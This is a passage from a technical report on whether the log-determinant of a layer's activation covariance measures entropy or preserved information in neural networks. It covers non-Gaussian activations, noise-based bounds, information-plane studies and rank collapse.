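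Splitting the logarithm gives $D=-h(f)-\int f\log g$. The logarithm of $g$ is a constant plus a quadratic function of $x$, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance, which $f$ and $g$ share. Hence $-\int f\log g=-\int g\log g=h(g)$, and $D=h(g)-h(f)$. Written out,

$$h(f)=\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\log\det\Sigma-D(f\,\|\,g)$$

The online collection StatProofBook uses the same argument to prove that, among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. For any other distribution, the Gaussian formula gives an upper bound on the entropy, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

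Rearranging gives $\log\det\Sigma=2h(f)+2D(f\,\|\,g)-d\log(2\pi e)$. Training can therefore raise the log-determinant by raising the entropy or by making the activations less Gaussian.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, write that the approximation works well for learning linear transformations because these cannot change how Gaussian a distribution is. This is exactly true for an invertible matrix $A$. Replacing $X$ by $AX$ adds $\log|\det A|$ to the entropy and $2\log|\det A|$ to the log-determinant, so the divergence stays the same. A linear map to fewer dimensions can change the divergence, since a weighted sum of many independent quantities tends to be more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. A nonlinear layer can change the divergence in either direction by any amount.

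### Circles, crosses and hairballs

Suppose the activations of two units, taken as points in the plane, are spread evenly around a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ centred on the origin. Each unit is $\sqrt2$ times the cosine or sine of a random angle, so its variance is $2\times\frac12=1$. The covariance between the units is zero, so the covariance matrix is the identity and the Gaussian formula gives 2.84 nats. But a circle has no area, so the distribution has no density on the plane. Koliander and colleagues call the differential entropy undefined in such cases. Many others set it to minus infinity, the limit for thinner and thinner rings. A ring of width 0.1 around this circle has area 0.89 and entropy −0.12 nats, and a ring of width 0.001 has entropy −4.72 nats, while the formula gives 2.84 nats for both.

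Differential entropy is minus infinity even when the data lose only one dimension. Points on a circle can still take any angle, and they have lost only one of their two dimensions. Likewise, if the activation vectors in a layer of 512 units all have the same length, they lose one dimension out of 512 and their entropy is minus infinity, while the log-determinant may still have an ordinary finite value.

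Checking each unit separately doesn't help either. Let $s$ be standard normal, let the first unit be $s$, and let the second be $s$ or $-s$ depending on a coin toss. Each unit is exactly Gaussian with variance 1 and their covariance is zero, but all the points lie on two crossed lines.

Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Radial-VCReg*, ran gradient descent directly on points from such an X-shaped distribution with identity covariance. Their baseline, VCReg, a loss that pushes variances up to a threshold and covariances to zero, left the points where they were because both targets were already met. The log-determinant would not remove the cross shape either. Its gradient with respect to a point $x_i$ is $\frac2n\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu)$, which points straight outwards for identity covariance, so the cross would grow but keep its shape.

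Salakhutdinov and Hinton warn that a nonlinear network can learn to produce such shapes when its training objective contains the Gaussian approximation. They write that the optimisation "cheats" by making the approximation as bad as it can. The outputs come to resemble a hairball, with a large determinant but very low entropy, because "the density is concentrated into the hairs rather than filling the space". Rutquist repeats the warning when he introduces his objective. Salakhutdinov and Hinton avoided the problem by training the network on which images belong together, which needs no estimate of entropy.

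The published evidence for hairballs in actual training is thin. Salakhutdinov and Hinton report no experiment on it and refer to work by Zemel and Hinton from around 1990. What seems to be the same work, Zemel and Hinton's *Discovering Viewpoint-Invariant Relationships That Characterize Objects*, describes a network with two halves, each of which receives one end of an object in an image and produces four numbers. Training maximised

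$$\frac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{a+b}}{\det\Sigma_{a-b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the output vectors of the two halves. The numerator stops the four outputs from becoming linearly dependent, so that the network doesn't find the same quantity four times. The objective reached about 7 bits. Zemel and Hinton found the outputs hard to interpret, because they were a nonlinear function of the object's position, orientation and size, but reported no hairballs. In that experiment only the final layer's weights were trainable, on top of 200 fixed nonlinear units, so the network had little freedom to fold its outputs into strands.

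Kuang and colleagues measured how far a modern network's outputs are from Gaussian. The length of a Gaussian vector with $d$ independent standard entries has a known distribution, concentrated near $\sqrt d$. They calculated the average distance the outputs' lengths would have to move to match this distribution. This distance was 17.15 for an untrained network. After training with VICReg, which is VCReg plus a term that pulls together the outputs for two versions of an image, it was 8.17, so the covariance penalties had left the outputs clearly non-Gaussian. Adding a loss on the lengths reduced it to 0.79.

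Correcting the lengths improved accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the accuracy of a classifier on top of the learned features rose from 64.2% to 66.0% when the loss acted on 512 outputs, and from 68.0% to 68.3% when it acted on 2,048. Kuang and colleagues note that the right lengths are necessary but not sufficient for a Gaussian distribution.

A non-Gaussian shape can also be a sign that the network has learned something. Rutquist trained a network on simulated films of a clock face, then approximately recovered the sine and cosine of the angle between the hands as weighted sums of the network's 16 outputs. Plotted against each other, the two sums form a blurred ring. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) goes further and recommends reducing entropy as the way to find a distribution's structure. It assumes that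 the distributions worth learning are nearly low-dimensional, so their differential entropy should be very small.

### Tanh and ReLU units

Rutquist used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, in every layer. It squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which solves the problem of unlimited growth: no unit can have a variance above 1, so by Hadamard's inequality the log-determinant can't exceed 0. The same limit creates a different problem. Suppose that the weighted sum entering a tanh unit is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$:

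| $s$ | Log-variance of the activation | Entropy by the Gaussian formula | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| 10 | −0.08 | 1.38 | −10.9 |

At $s=10$ the unit is saturated, with activations piled up near the two ends of the range. About three quarters of them round to −1.00 or 1.00. Larger weights bring the variance closer to its maximum, so the log-determinant favours them, while the entropy collapses. The highest entropy for a unit confined to this range belongs to an even spread over it, which has a variance of only 1/3 and a log-variance of −1.10. (Tanh is one-to-one, so with unlimited precision the activation would still determine the weighted sum. With any rounding or noise it would not.)

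Saturated units can also be redundant in a way that the log-determinant can't detect. Take three units that are always −1 or 1, where the third is the product of the other two. The layer has only four activation vectors:

$$(1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,-1),\quad(-1,1,-1),\quad(-1,-1,1)$$

Suppose three tanh units saturate at ±1 and the third always equals the product of the first two. If the four possible activation vectors are equally common, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. The log-determinant is then 0, the highest value possible for three tanh units, even though the first two units determine the third. Sixteen such units, the size of Rutquist's output layer, can reach the maximum with only 20 different activation vectors, so their entropy can be as low as $\log20\approx3.0$ nats. Sixteen independent units, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, would have 65,536 different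 vectors and an entropy of 11.1 nats.

Rutquist hypothesises that his other training term, which penalises the squared change in every activation from one film frame to the next, prevents such bad distributions. A simple calculation gives this some support. A unit that jumps from −1 to 1 in a single frame incurs a penalty of 4, but if it makes the same move evenly over 100 frames the penalty is $100\times0.02^2=0.04$. The penalty thus discourages abrupt switching, but it doesn't rule out slow movement along a thin curve. Neither of Rutquist's two experiments measured the entropy.

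ReLU units depart from the Gaussian in a different way. If the weighted sum is standard normal, the activation is exactly 0 for half of all inputs. Its variance is $\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.34$, so the Gaussian formula gives an entropy of 0.88 nats. The true differential entropy is minus infinity, because half the probability sits on a single point. When activations are rounded to the nearest 0.01, the Gaussian formula predicts an entropy of 5.49 nats, but the actual value is 3.36.

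In a layer of ReLU units, different inputs switch off different units. If ten units are independent and each is active for half of inputs, all ten are active for only one input in 1,024. The other activation vectors lie on flat faces of zero to nine dimensions. The covariance matrix averages over these faces and can easily have full rank.

### Entropy on the occupied subspace

When $\Sigma$ is singular, the Gaussian entropy formula gives minus infinity, even if the layer's activations vary a great deal within the subspace they occupy. One remedy is to measure density per unit of volume within that subspace instead of in the whole space.

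Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, needed this for a study of how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They passed a model's activations through a filter that kept only a few of the 2,048 directions, so the covariance matrix was singular by design. For a Gaussian vector whose covariance matrix has rank $r$ and non-zero eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_r$, they proved that the entropy on the subspace is

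$$h_r=\frac r2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log\lambda_i$$

Cho and colleagues call this the Hausdorff differential entropy, after Hausdorff measure, which extends length and area to sets inside a larger space. The proof is the same as for the ordinary formula, with the zero eigenvalues left out. They use the result to justify measuring information by variance. The result supports this only for Gaussian activations, and even then the entropy grows with the logarithm of the variance in each direction.

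Suppose the three units $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ were Gaussian, with the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0 found earlier. The entropy on their plane is $2.84+\frac12\log3=3.39$ nats, while the entropy of $a$ and $b$ alone is 2.84. The extra 0.55 nats carry no information. They arise because the map from $(a,b)$ to $(a,b,a+b)$ stretches every area by a factor of $\sqrt3$. Koliander and colleagues show that adding units that are always zero leaves the entropy on the subspace unchanged, because it causes no stretching.

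The subspace formula also requires deciding which eigenvalues are zero. If a little noise raises the third eigenvalue of the example from 0 to 0.001, the ordinary formula applies again and gives 1.35 nats. As that eigenvalue shrinks, the ordinary entropy falls towards minus infinity, but at exactly zero the subspace formula gives 3.39 nats. The ordinary and subspace entropies are not comparable here, because one is the logarithm of a volume and the other the logarithm of an area. For the same reason, subspace entropies can't be compared between layers of different rank.

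Koliander and colleagues also define the entropy for curved sets. The circle of radius $\sqrt2$ has length $2\pi\sqrt2\approx8.89$, so points spread evenly along it have an entropy of $\log8.89\approx2.18$ nats. The formula for rank-$r$ Gaussians still gives 2.84, because the circle's covariance matrix has full rank. The definition for curved sets requires knowing the set on which the activations lie, and that set must have the same dimension everywhere. A ReLU layer fails the second condition because its activations lie on faces of different dimensions. For a trained network, the set is also unknown. Researchers who drop the Gaussian assumption have to estimate the entropy from samples, for example by score matching, which trains a second model to approximate the gradient of the log-density.

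## Whether the log-determinant measures preserved information

Even an exact value for a layer's entropy would leave open how much of the network's input the layer preserves. The mutual information between the input $X$ and the activation vector $T$ is

$$I(X;T)=h(T)-h(T\mid X)$$

where $h(T\mid X)$ is the entropy that $T$ still has once we know the input. Raising the log-determinant raises an upper limit on $h(T)$. This bears on information only if $h(T\mid X)$ is finite and stays the same.

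### Networks without noise

An ordinary network always produces the same activations for the same input. Given the input, $T$ is therefore a single point, whose differential entropy is minus infinity. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that the mutual information between the input and $T$ is then infinite if the inputs vary continuously and $h(T)$ is finite. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove this in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* for almost every choice of weights when the units are tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero). Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that such a network can store its input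 in arbitrarily fine variations of the activations, even if deeper layers have fewer units.

A layer's output can have infinite mutual information with its input even when the layer loses much of that input. A single ReLU unit that receives a standard normal number outputs 0 for half of all inputs, and no later layer can distinguish those inputs. The unit passes on the other half with infinite precision, which makes the mutual information infinite.

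With a finite dataset, the information is finite but usually constant. If $n$ equally likely inputs all produce different activation vectors, the vector identifies the input and the information is $\log n$, whatever the weights. Even when Goldfeld and colleagues rounded every activation in a classifier of handwritten digits to one of two values, the entropy of each layer stayed at about 9.21 nats throughout training, which is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of images they used.

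Entropy, by contrast, changes even when no information is lost. Rescaling the activations is one case. More generally, an invertible function $\phi$ applied to each unit changes the entropy by the average logarithm of its slope:

$$h(\phi(T))=h(T)+\sum_{i=1}^{d}E\big[\log\phi'(T_i)\big]$$

Tanh always lowers entropy because its slope is never above 1. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs lowers the entropy of a standard normal unit by $\frac12\log10\approx1.15$ nats. Both functions are invertible, so neither loses information.

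A linear layer that is wider than its input is the extreme case. If the weight matrix $W$ maps $m$ inputs to $d>m$ units, the activation covariance matrix is $W\Sigma_XW^{\top}$, where $\Sigma_X$ is the input covariance matrix. Its rank is at most $m$, so it is singular and its log-determinant is minus infinity. Yet if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, the next layer can recover all $m$ inputs exactly, just as it can recover $a$ and $b$ from the units $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Applying tanh to the weighted sums can raise the rank to $d$, which makes the log-determinant finite, but the activation vectors still lie on an $m$-dimensional surface, so their differential entropy remains minus infinity.

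### Adding noise

Suppose that independent Gaussian noise $\xi$ with variance $v$ reaches every unit, so the next layer receives $T+\xi$. Once we know the input, only the noise is uncertain:

$$h(T+\xi\mid X)=h(\xi)=\frac d2\log(2\pi e\,v)$$

The noise adds $v$ to every eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, so the covariance matrix of $T+\xi$ is $\Sigma+vI$. The Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance matrix, so

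$$h(T+\xi)\le\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\log\det(\Sigma+vI)$$

Subtracting gives the bound that Tran (2026) derives in *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*:

$$I(X;T+\xi)\le\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{\Sigma}{v}\Big)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{v}\Big)$$

The two sides are equal if the activations are Gaussian. For any other distribution the right side is only an upper bound, and the gap can be large for the saturated and ring-shaped layers described earlier.

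For a layer with eigenvalues 4 and 0.01 and noise variance 0.1, the large eigenvalue contributes $\frac12\log41\approx1.86$ nats and the small one $\frac12\log1.1\approx0.05$, for a total of 1.90. The table compares this layer with four others at noise variances of 0.1 and 0.001.

| Eigenvalues | Log-determinant | Bound at $v=0.1$ (nats) | Bound at $v=0.001$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.01 | −3.22 | 1.90 | 5.35 |
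| 4 and 0.005 | −3.91 | 1.88 | 5.04 |
| 4 and 0 | −∞ | 1.86 | 4.15 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | −3.22 | 1.10 | 5.30 |
| 2.005 and 2.005 | 1.39 | 3.05 | 7.60 |

At $v=0.1$ the noise variance is much larger than the variance in the weak direction, so removing that direction lowers the bound by only 0.05 nats, even though it sends the log-determinant to minus infinity. At the same $v$, the bounds for two layers with the same log-determinant, −3.22, differ by 0.8 nats. At $v=0.001$ they differ by at most 0.05 nats, because when $v$ is far below every eigenvalue the bound is approximately $\frac12\log\det\Sigma-\frac d2\log v$. The log-determinant therefore tracks information, up to a constant, if the activations are roughly Gaussian and every unit receives the same noise, with a variance well below the smallest eigenvalue.

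### Whose noise?

Ordinary networks add no such noise in training or in use, so the analyst chooses its variance. Computer rounding is too fine to serve as this noise. When Saxe and colleagues calculated the information at full machine precision for a dataset of 4,096 inputs, most layers stayed at 12 bits, the maximum for that many inputs.

The choice matters because, as with the rescaled ReLU unit earlier, a network can change the scale of a layer without changing its output. Saxe and colleagues work out the effect on information for a linear network with one hidden unit. If the unit's variance is 4 and the noise variance 0.1, the information is 1.86 nats. Dividing the activation by 10 lowers the variance to 0.04 and the information to 0.17 nats. Tran proves this for any layer that can be rescaled and feeds a linear output: shrinking the layer and enlarging the next weights drives the bound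 to zero while every prediction stays the same. Tran's remedy is to change the noise along with the activations. With a noise covariance matrix $N$, the bound becomes

$$\frac12\log\frac{\det(\Sigma+N)}{\det N}$$

and an invertible linear map applied to both activations and noise multiplies the two determinants by the same factor. This works only if there is some reason to choose one $N$ over another.

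Adding noise only in the analysis can also make the calculated information violate the data processing inequality, under which a later layer can't carry more information about the input than an earlier one. Suppose a unit with variance 0.04 feeds a second unit that multiplies it by 10. With noise of variance 0.1 added separately to each, the calculated information rises from 0.168 to 1.857 nats. If the first unit's noise were real, the second unit would multiply it by 10 too, and the information would fall slightly, from 0.168 to 0.167 nats.

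Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by building noise into the network during both training and use. The noise variance is then a property of the network, so the bound applies without any arbitrary choice. Their digit classifier, which used tanh units, made 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5.

In ordinary networks, low variance is weak evidence that a unit carries no information. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) examined 180 autoencoders, networks that compress each input into a short list of numbers and try to rebuild the input from it. Some positions in the list barely varied from input to input, and counted as collapsed under the usual variance and entropy criteria alike. After correcting for scale, Clapham and colleagues could still decode the class label and other properties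 of the input from collapsed positions.

### Infomax and the coding rate

In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed the infomax principle, which says that a layer's output should preserve as much information about its input as the layer's noise and weight constraints allow. For a linear layer with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance $v$ in every unit, this means maximising $\frac12\log\det(I+\Sigma/v)$.

Infomax differs from maximising the log-determinant when noise is strong. Suppose each of two units must copy one of two independent Gaussian inputs, with variances 4 and 1. If each copies a different input, the bound is $\frac12\log\big((1+4/v)(1+1/v)\big)$. If both copy the stronger input, the eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and the bound is $\frac12\log(1+8/v)$. At a noise variance of $v=0.1$, different copies carry 3.06 nats and duplicates carry 2.20. At $v=10$, duplicates carry more, 0.29 nats against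 0.22, because two noisy copies of one signal partly average out the noise. The two arrangements carry equal information at $v=4/3$. The log-determinant of the duplicated layer is minus infinity at every noise level, so maximising it always favours different copies.

The coding rate arrives at the same formula from data compression. It is roughly the number of nats needed to encode each activation vector if the total squared error may average $\varepsilon^2$:

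$$R=\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\Sigma\Big)$$

The coding rate is the noisy-channel bound with $v=\varepsilon^2/d$. To explain it, Zhouyin and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*, divide the volume of the cloud of activation vectors, blurred by the permitted error, by the volume of one error ball. The logarithm of this ratio is the length of a code that identifies which ball a vector is in. The layer with eigenvalues 4 and 0.01 has a coding rate of 1.90 nats, or 2.75 bits, when the permitted error is $\varepsilon^2=0.2$. The training method maximal coding rate reduction compares the rate for all inputs with the rates within each class.

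### Correlative mutual information

The log-determinant of one layer takes no account of where the layer's spread comes from. Bozkurt, Pehlevan and Erdogan (2023), in *Correlative Information Maximization*, use a measure that does. Let $R_{k+1}$ be the matrix of second moments of layer $k+1$. Let $R_e$ be the matching matrix for the error in predicting that layer linearly from layer $k$, with a small penalty on large prediction weights. The correlative mutual information of the two layers is

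$$\frac12\log\det(R_{k+1}+\epsilon I)-\frac12\log\det(R_e+\epsilon I)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that plays the part of the noise variance.

Spread in layer $k+1$ that layer $k$ can't linearly explain appears in both terms of the correlative mutual information and cancels. A unit that produced random numbers unrelated to layer $k$ would therefore raise the log-determinant but not the correlative mutual information. The subtraction also prevents a layer from increasing the measure without limit by making its activations larger. Bozkurt and colleagues give an equal expression that uses the spread of layer $k$ and the error in predicting it from layer $k+1$. The error term is never below its value for perfect prediction, so the correlative mutual information cannot exceed $\frac12\log\det(I+R_k/\epsilon)$, which depends only on layer $k$.

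The drawback is that correlative mutual information measures only linear dependence. If a layer computes only $|X|$ from the three-valued $X$ of the earlier example, the average product of the two is zero, and so is their correlative mutual information, although their true mutual information is 0.64 nats. Bozkurt and colleagues built networks around this objective, and their training results are covered later in this report.

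### Estimating information during training

Log-determinants also entered a dispute about how networks learn. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) describes two phases of training, a fast one that reduces error and a slow one, called compression, in which layers lose information about the input. It credits compression with helping networks generalise to new data. The original measurements sorted each tanh activation into one of 30 equal intervals, or bins, and computed the entropy of the result. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression, but it disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU. Spacing the bins differently also removed it from most tanh layers. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned entropy measures how tightly activation vectors cluster.

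Zhouyin and Liu proposed the LogDet estimator as a more reliable instrument. It assigns a layer the entropy

$$H_D(T)=\frac12\log\det(I+\beta\Sigma)$$

which is the noisy-channel bound with $v=1/\beta$. They set $\beta$ to 100 times the number of units. The estimated information between two layers is the sum of their separate values minus the value for both layers together. Apart from centring, this is the correlative mutual information with $\epsilon=1/\beta$, so it detects only linear dependence.

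Using 3,000 test images, they tracked fully connected networks for digits and CIFAR-10. In most networks the estimated information about the input rose and then fell, with ReLU as well as tanh units, contrary to Saxe and colleagues. The estimated information between each layer's own input and output fell mainly in the first layer and rose in most later ones. When they froze the first layer's weights, the fall moved to the second layer. They concluded that the first layer compresses and later layers mostly learn to transmit.

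The estimates for the first layer on CIFAR-10 are the least reliable. The joint covariance matrix covers 3,072 input values and 1,024 units, so it has 4,096 eigenvalues, but at most 2,999 of them can be non-zero with 3,000 centred images. Part of the estimate therefore depends on the sample size.

Later work avoided assuming noise or Gaussian activations. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. The mutual information between the input and a layer is then finite and equals the entropy of the layer's activation patterns. Counting patterns estimates this entropy reliably only for layers of up to about ten units with 10,000 images. Within that limit, most networks lost at least a quarter of the peak information by the end of training.

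### Measuring recovery directly

A layer's output can preserve information that no practical decoder could extract, so another approach is to rebuild the layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They fitted a linear decoder for each convolutional layer and measured the share of the input's variance it recovered on new images. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last in seven of the networks.

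Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's input and divided by the layer's number of output channels. This ratio predicted recovery better than depth did. Where it was below 1, the decoder recovered nearly everything at any depth, and in every network recovery fell as the ratio rose. Four layers of one network had identical dimensions, yet recovery ranged from 38% to 85%. The log-determinant of a layer's output can't supply this ratio because it doesn't compare the output with the dimension of the input.

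Recovered variance also differs from information, since it gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. But the experiment shows that trained layers keep less than they could, because layers of the same width that Spiridonov and colleagues trained to preserve their input recovered more variance in nearly every case.

### Should a layer keep everything?

A classifier needs only a small part of the information in its input. The label of a handwritten digit holds at most $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats, while the image also contains slant, pen thickness and scanner noise. The information bottleneck, which Shwartz-Ziv develops with Naftali Tishby, turns this into an objective of keeping the information $I(T;Y)$ about the label $Y$ high and the total information $I(X;T)$ low. The log-determinant concerns only the total. If the eigenvalue 4 in the worked example came from lighting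 and the eigenvalue 0.01 from the shape of the object, lighting would account for 1.86 of the 1.90 nats.

The last hidden layer of a successful classifier often has the lowest possible log-determinant. In neural collapse, the activation vectors in this layer gather at one point per class, and the points are equally far apart. For ten classes, these points span only nine directions. If the layer has 512 units, 503 eigenvalues are zero at full collapse. Maximising the layer's log-determinant would work against this arrangement.

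Neural collapse is not necessary for good accuracy, however. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) cite reversible networks, which allow little collapse by design but match the best accuracy. They also trained about 500 models with built-in noise, which makes the information finite. Low information did not reliably coincide with tight class clusters, and the relation reversed under some training settings. Strong noise lowers information without any clustering.

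The evidence that discarding information helps a network generalise is similarly mixed. Nothnagel and Geiger compared information and accuracy in 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. More information went with higher accuracy in 12 and lower accuracy in 4, with no clear relation in 3. Two of the 12 involve layers too wide for a reliable estimate. A layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task, and the total amount of information does not distinguish the two. In some of Tran's 288 training runs, extra compression raised the loss on held-out data.

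Saxe and colleagues measured relevant and irrelevant information separately in a linear network with 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the correct output. During training, the information about the other 70 inputs rose and then fell. The total information showed no such fall, so measuring only the total would have missed the network's selection of relevant inputs.

This supports a reply to the bottleneck objection. By the data processing inequality, later layers cannot recover information that an early layer discards, but they can still discard what it keeps. A floor under the entropy of the intermediate layers therefore leaves selection to the layers after them, provided the floor does not extend to the last layer. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that in a network that makes no errors, every layer holds all the information about the label,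 so there is no strict trade-off between compression and prediction across the layers. That result concerns prediction and does not settle which layers a network can learn best from limited data.

The reply is weaker for narrow layers. Suppose a layer has a single unit, with weights of limited size, and receives the lighting and the shape from the example above. The log-determinant is highest when the unit copies the lighting, and no later layer can then recover the shape. A layer with two units can copy both. Amplifying the shape until its variance is also 4 then raises the log-determinant by $\log400\approx6.0$. At a noise variance of 0.1, the shape contributes 1.86 nats of information instead of 0.05.

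## Rank collapse and its relation to the log-determinant

A network applies its layers in sequence, so the loss of volume in each one accumulates. A layer of $d$ units with random Gaussian weights lowers the log-determinant by about $d$ nats on average. After enough such layers, the activation vectors for different inputs become nearly parallel, even before any training. This is called rank collapse.

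Activations can degenerate in other ways too. A layer with constant output produces the same vector for every input. In dimensional collapse, training leaves the activation vectors in a low-dimensional part of the available space, which may still have many dimensions. Anti-collapse penalties in self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, target this problem. Here is an example of each pattern in a layer of three units:

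| Pattern | Activation vectors for four inputs | Rank of the Gram matrix | Rank of $\Sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | (1,2,2) four times | 1 | 0 |
| Rank collapse | (1,2,2), (2,4,4), (−1,−2,−2), (3,6,6) | 1 | 1 |
| Dimensional collapse | (2,2,4), (2,0,2), (0,2,2), (0,0,0) | 2 | 2 |

The log-determinant of $\Sigma$ is minus infinity in all three cases, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them.

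### A stack of random linear layers

In a linear network with $d$ units in every layer and independent Gaussian weights of mean 0 and variance $1/d$, a layer with weight matrix $W$ changes the covariance matrix from $\Sigma$ to $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. The layer therefore adds $\log\det(WW^{\top})$ to the log-determinant.

The variance $1/d$ preserves the expected squared length of every vector $x$, because each of the $d$ entries of $Wx$ has variance $\|x\|^2/d$. The volume still shrinks. The determinant of $WW^{\top}$ is the squared volume of the parallelepiped that the rows of $W$ span. The first row has expected squared length 1. Only the part of the second row perpendicular to the first adds volume, and its expected squared length is $(d-1)/d$. For the third row it is $(d-2)/d$, and so on down to $1/d$. The logarithms of these numbers add up to $\log(d!/d^d)$, which is close to $-d$ for a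 large layer. The exact average is a little lower, because the average logarithm of a random quantity is below the logarithm of its average:

$$E\big[\log\det(WW^{\top})\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Big[\psi\Big(\frac k2\Big)+\log\frac2d\Big]$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For two units the sum is $\psi(\tfrac12)+\psi(1)=-1.96-0.58=-2.54$.

The fall is uneven across directions. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, give the long-run growth rate of every singular value of such a product of matrices. If the inputs have identity covariance, the singular values are the standard deviations of the activations along their principal axes. With weight variance $1/d$, the $k$-th largest changes per layer, on average, by the factor

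$$\exp\Big\{\frac12\Big[\psi\Big(\frac{d-k+1}{2}\Big)+\log\frac2d\Big]\Big\}$$

For two units the factors are 0.75 and 0.37, and their ratio is exactly 2. After 20 layers, one principal axis is typically about a million times as long as the other ($2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$), so nearly all activation vectors lie close to one line. The formula also gives the rates for wider layers:

| Units | Fall in log-determinant per layer | Fall per unit | Growth per layer of the ratio of largest to second-largest singular value | Growth per layer of the ratio of largest to smallest |
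|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.54 | 1.27 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 102.4 | 1.02 | 1.005 | 18.8 |

With 100 units per layer, the log-determinant falls by more than 1,000 nats in ten layers. But the second-largest singular value shrinks by only 0.5% per layer relative to the largest, so their ratio takes about 2,700 layers to fall by a factor of a million. The log-determinant therefore becomes very low long before the activation vectors become parallel.

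Feng and colleagues saw the same decline in a stack of 50 linear layers with 1,000 units each. The number of directions with measurable variance fell roughly exponentially with depth for each of the three common random initialisations they used.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, slows rank collapse but doesn't stop it. In *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) consider linear layers that compute $x+\gamma Wx$ with Gaussian weights and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They prove that the activations, divided by the norm of the whole weight product, still converge to a matrix of rank one as depth grows. One way to avoid this is to shrink $\gamma$ in proportion to one over the depth, so that each layer changes its input less in a deeper network.

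### ReLU layers

Nonlinear layers can collapse even when they are so wide that random fluctuations average out. In a very wide ReLU layer with Gaussian weights and no biases, two inputs whose vectors have cosine similarity $c$ get activation vectors with similarity

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi}$$

Perpendicular inputs have cosine similarity $c=0$, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.68 after four and 0.87 after ten. It rises because ReLU activations are never negative, so every vector gets a component in a shared direction, and each layer adds to it.

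Wide tanh networks lose dimensions more gradually. *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks* (Huang, 2018) tracks the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ divided by the sum of their squares. Like the effective rank, the ratio equals $d$ when all eigenvalues are equal. In random tanh networks, it fell from layer to layer at every width tested, but the activations did not collapse to rank one, and weak correlations between units remained.

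### Why collapsed activations stall training

For a single input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights entering an output unit is the last hidden layer's activation vector multiplied by a scalar, the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's weighted sum. If all activation vectors lie on one line, the gradients for all inputs lie on it too and differ only in size and sign. Daneshmand and colleagues call this directional gradient vanishing. A gradient can have a normal size and still point in a random direction unrelated to the input.

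They trained ReLU networks of 128 units per layer to classify Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Beyond about ten layers, networks without normalisation learned almost nothing in 75 passes through the data. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations over the batch, kept a high rank and lost little training accuracy even at 32 layers.

Two interventions suggest that rank causally affects training. Daneshmand and colleagues first used a short pre-training step, without labels, to raise the participation ratio in every layer of unnormalised networks. These networks then trained faster at large depth than networks with batch normalisation. In the second intervention, they reduced the rank of batch-normalised networks by drawing initial weights uniformly between 0 and $2/\sqrt d$ instead of between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the variance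 the same but makes the mean positive. With this change, two standard image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, could no longer fit CIFAR-10. The new weights may also have harmed training in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence about rank than the first.

### Isometry: a log-determinant without scale

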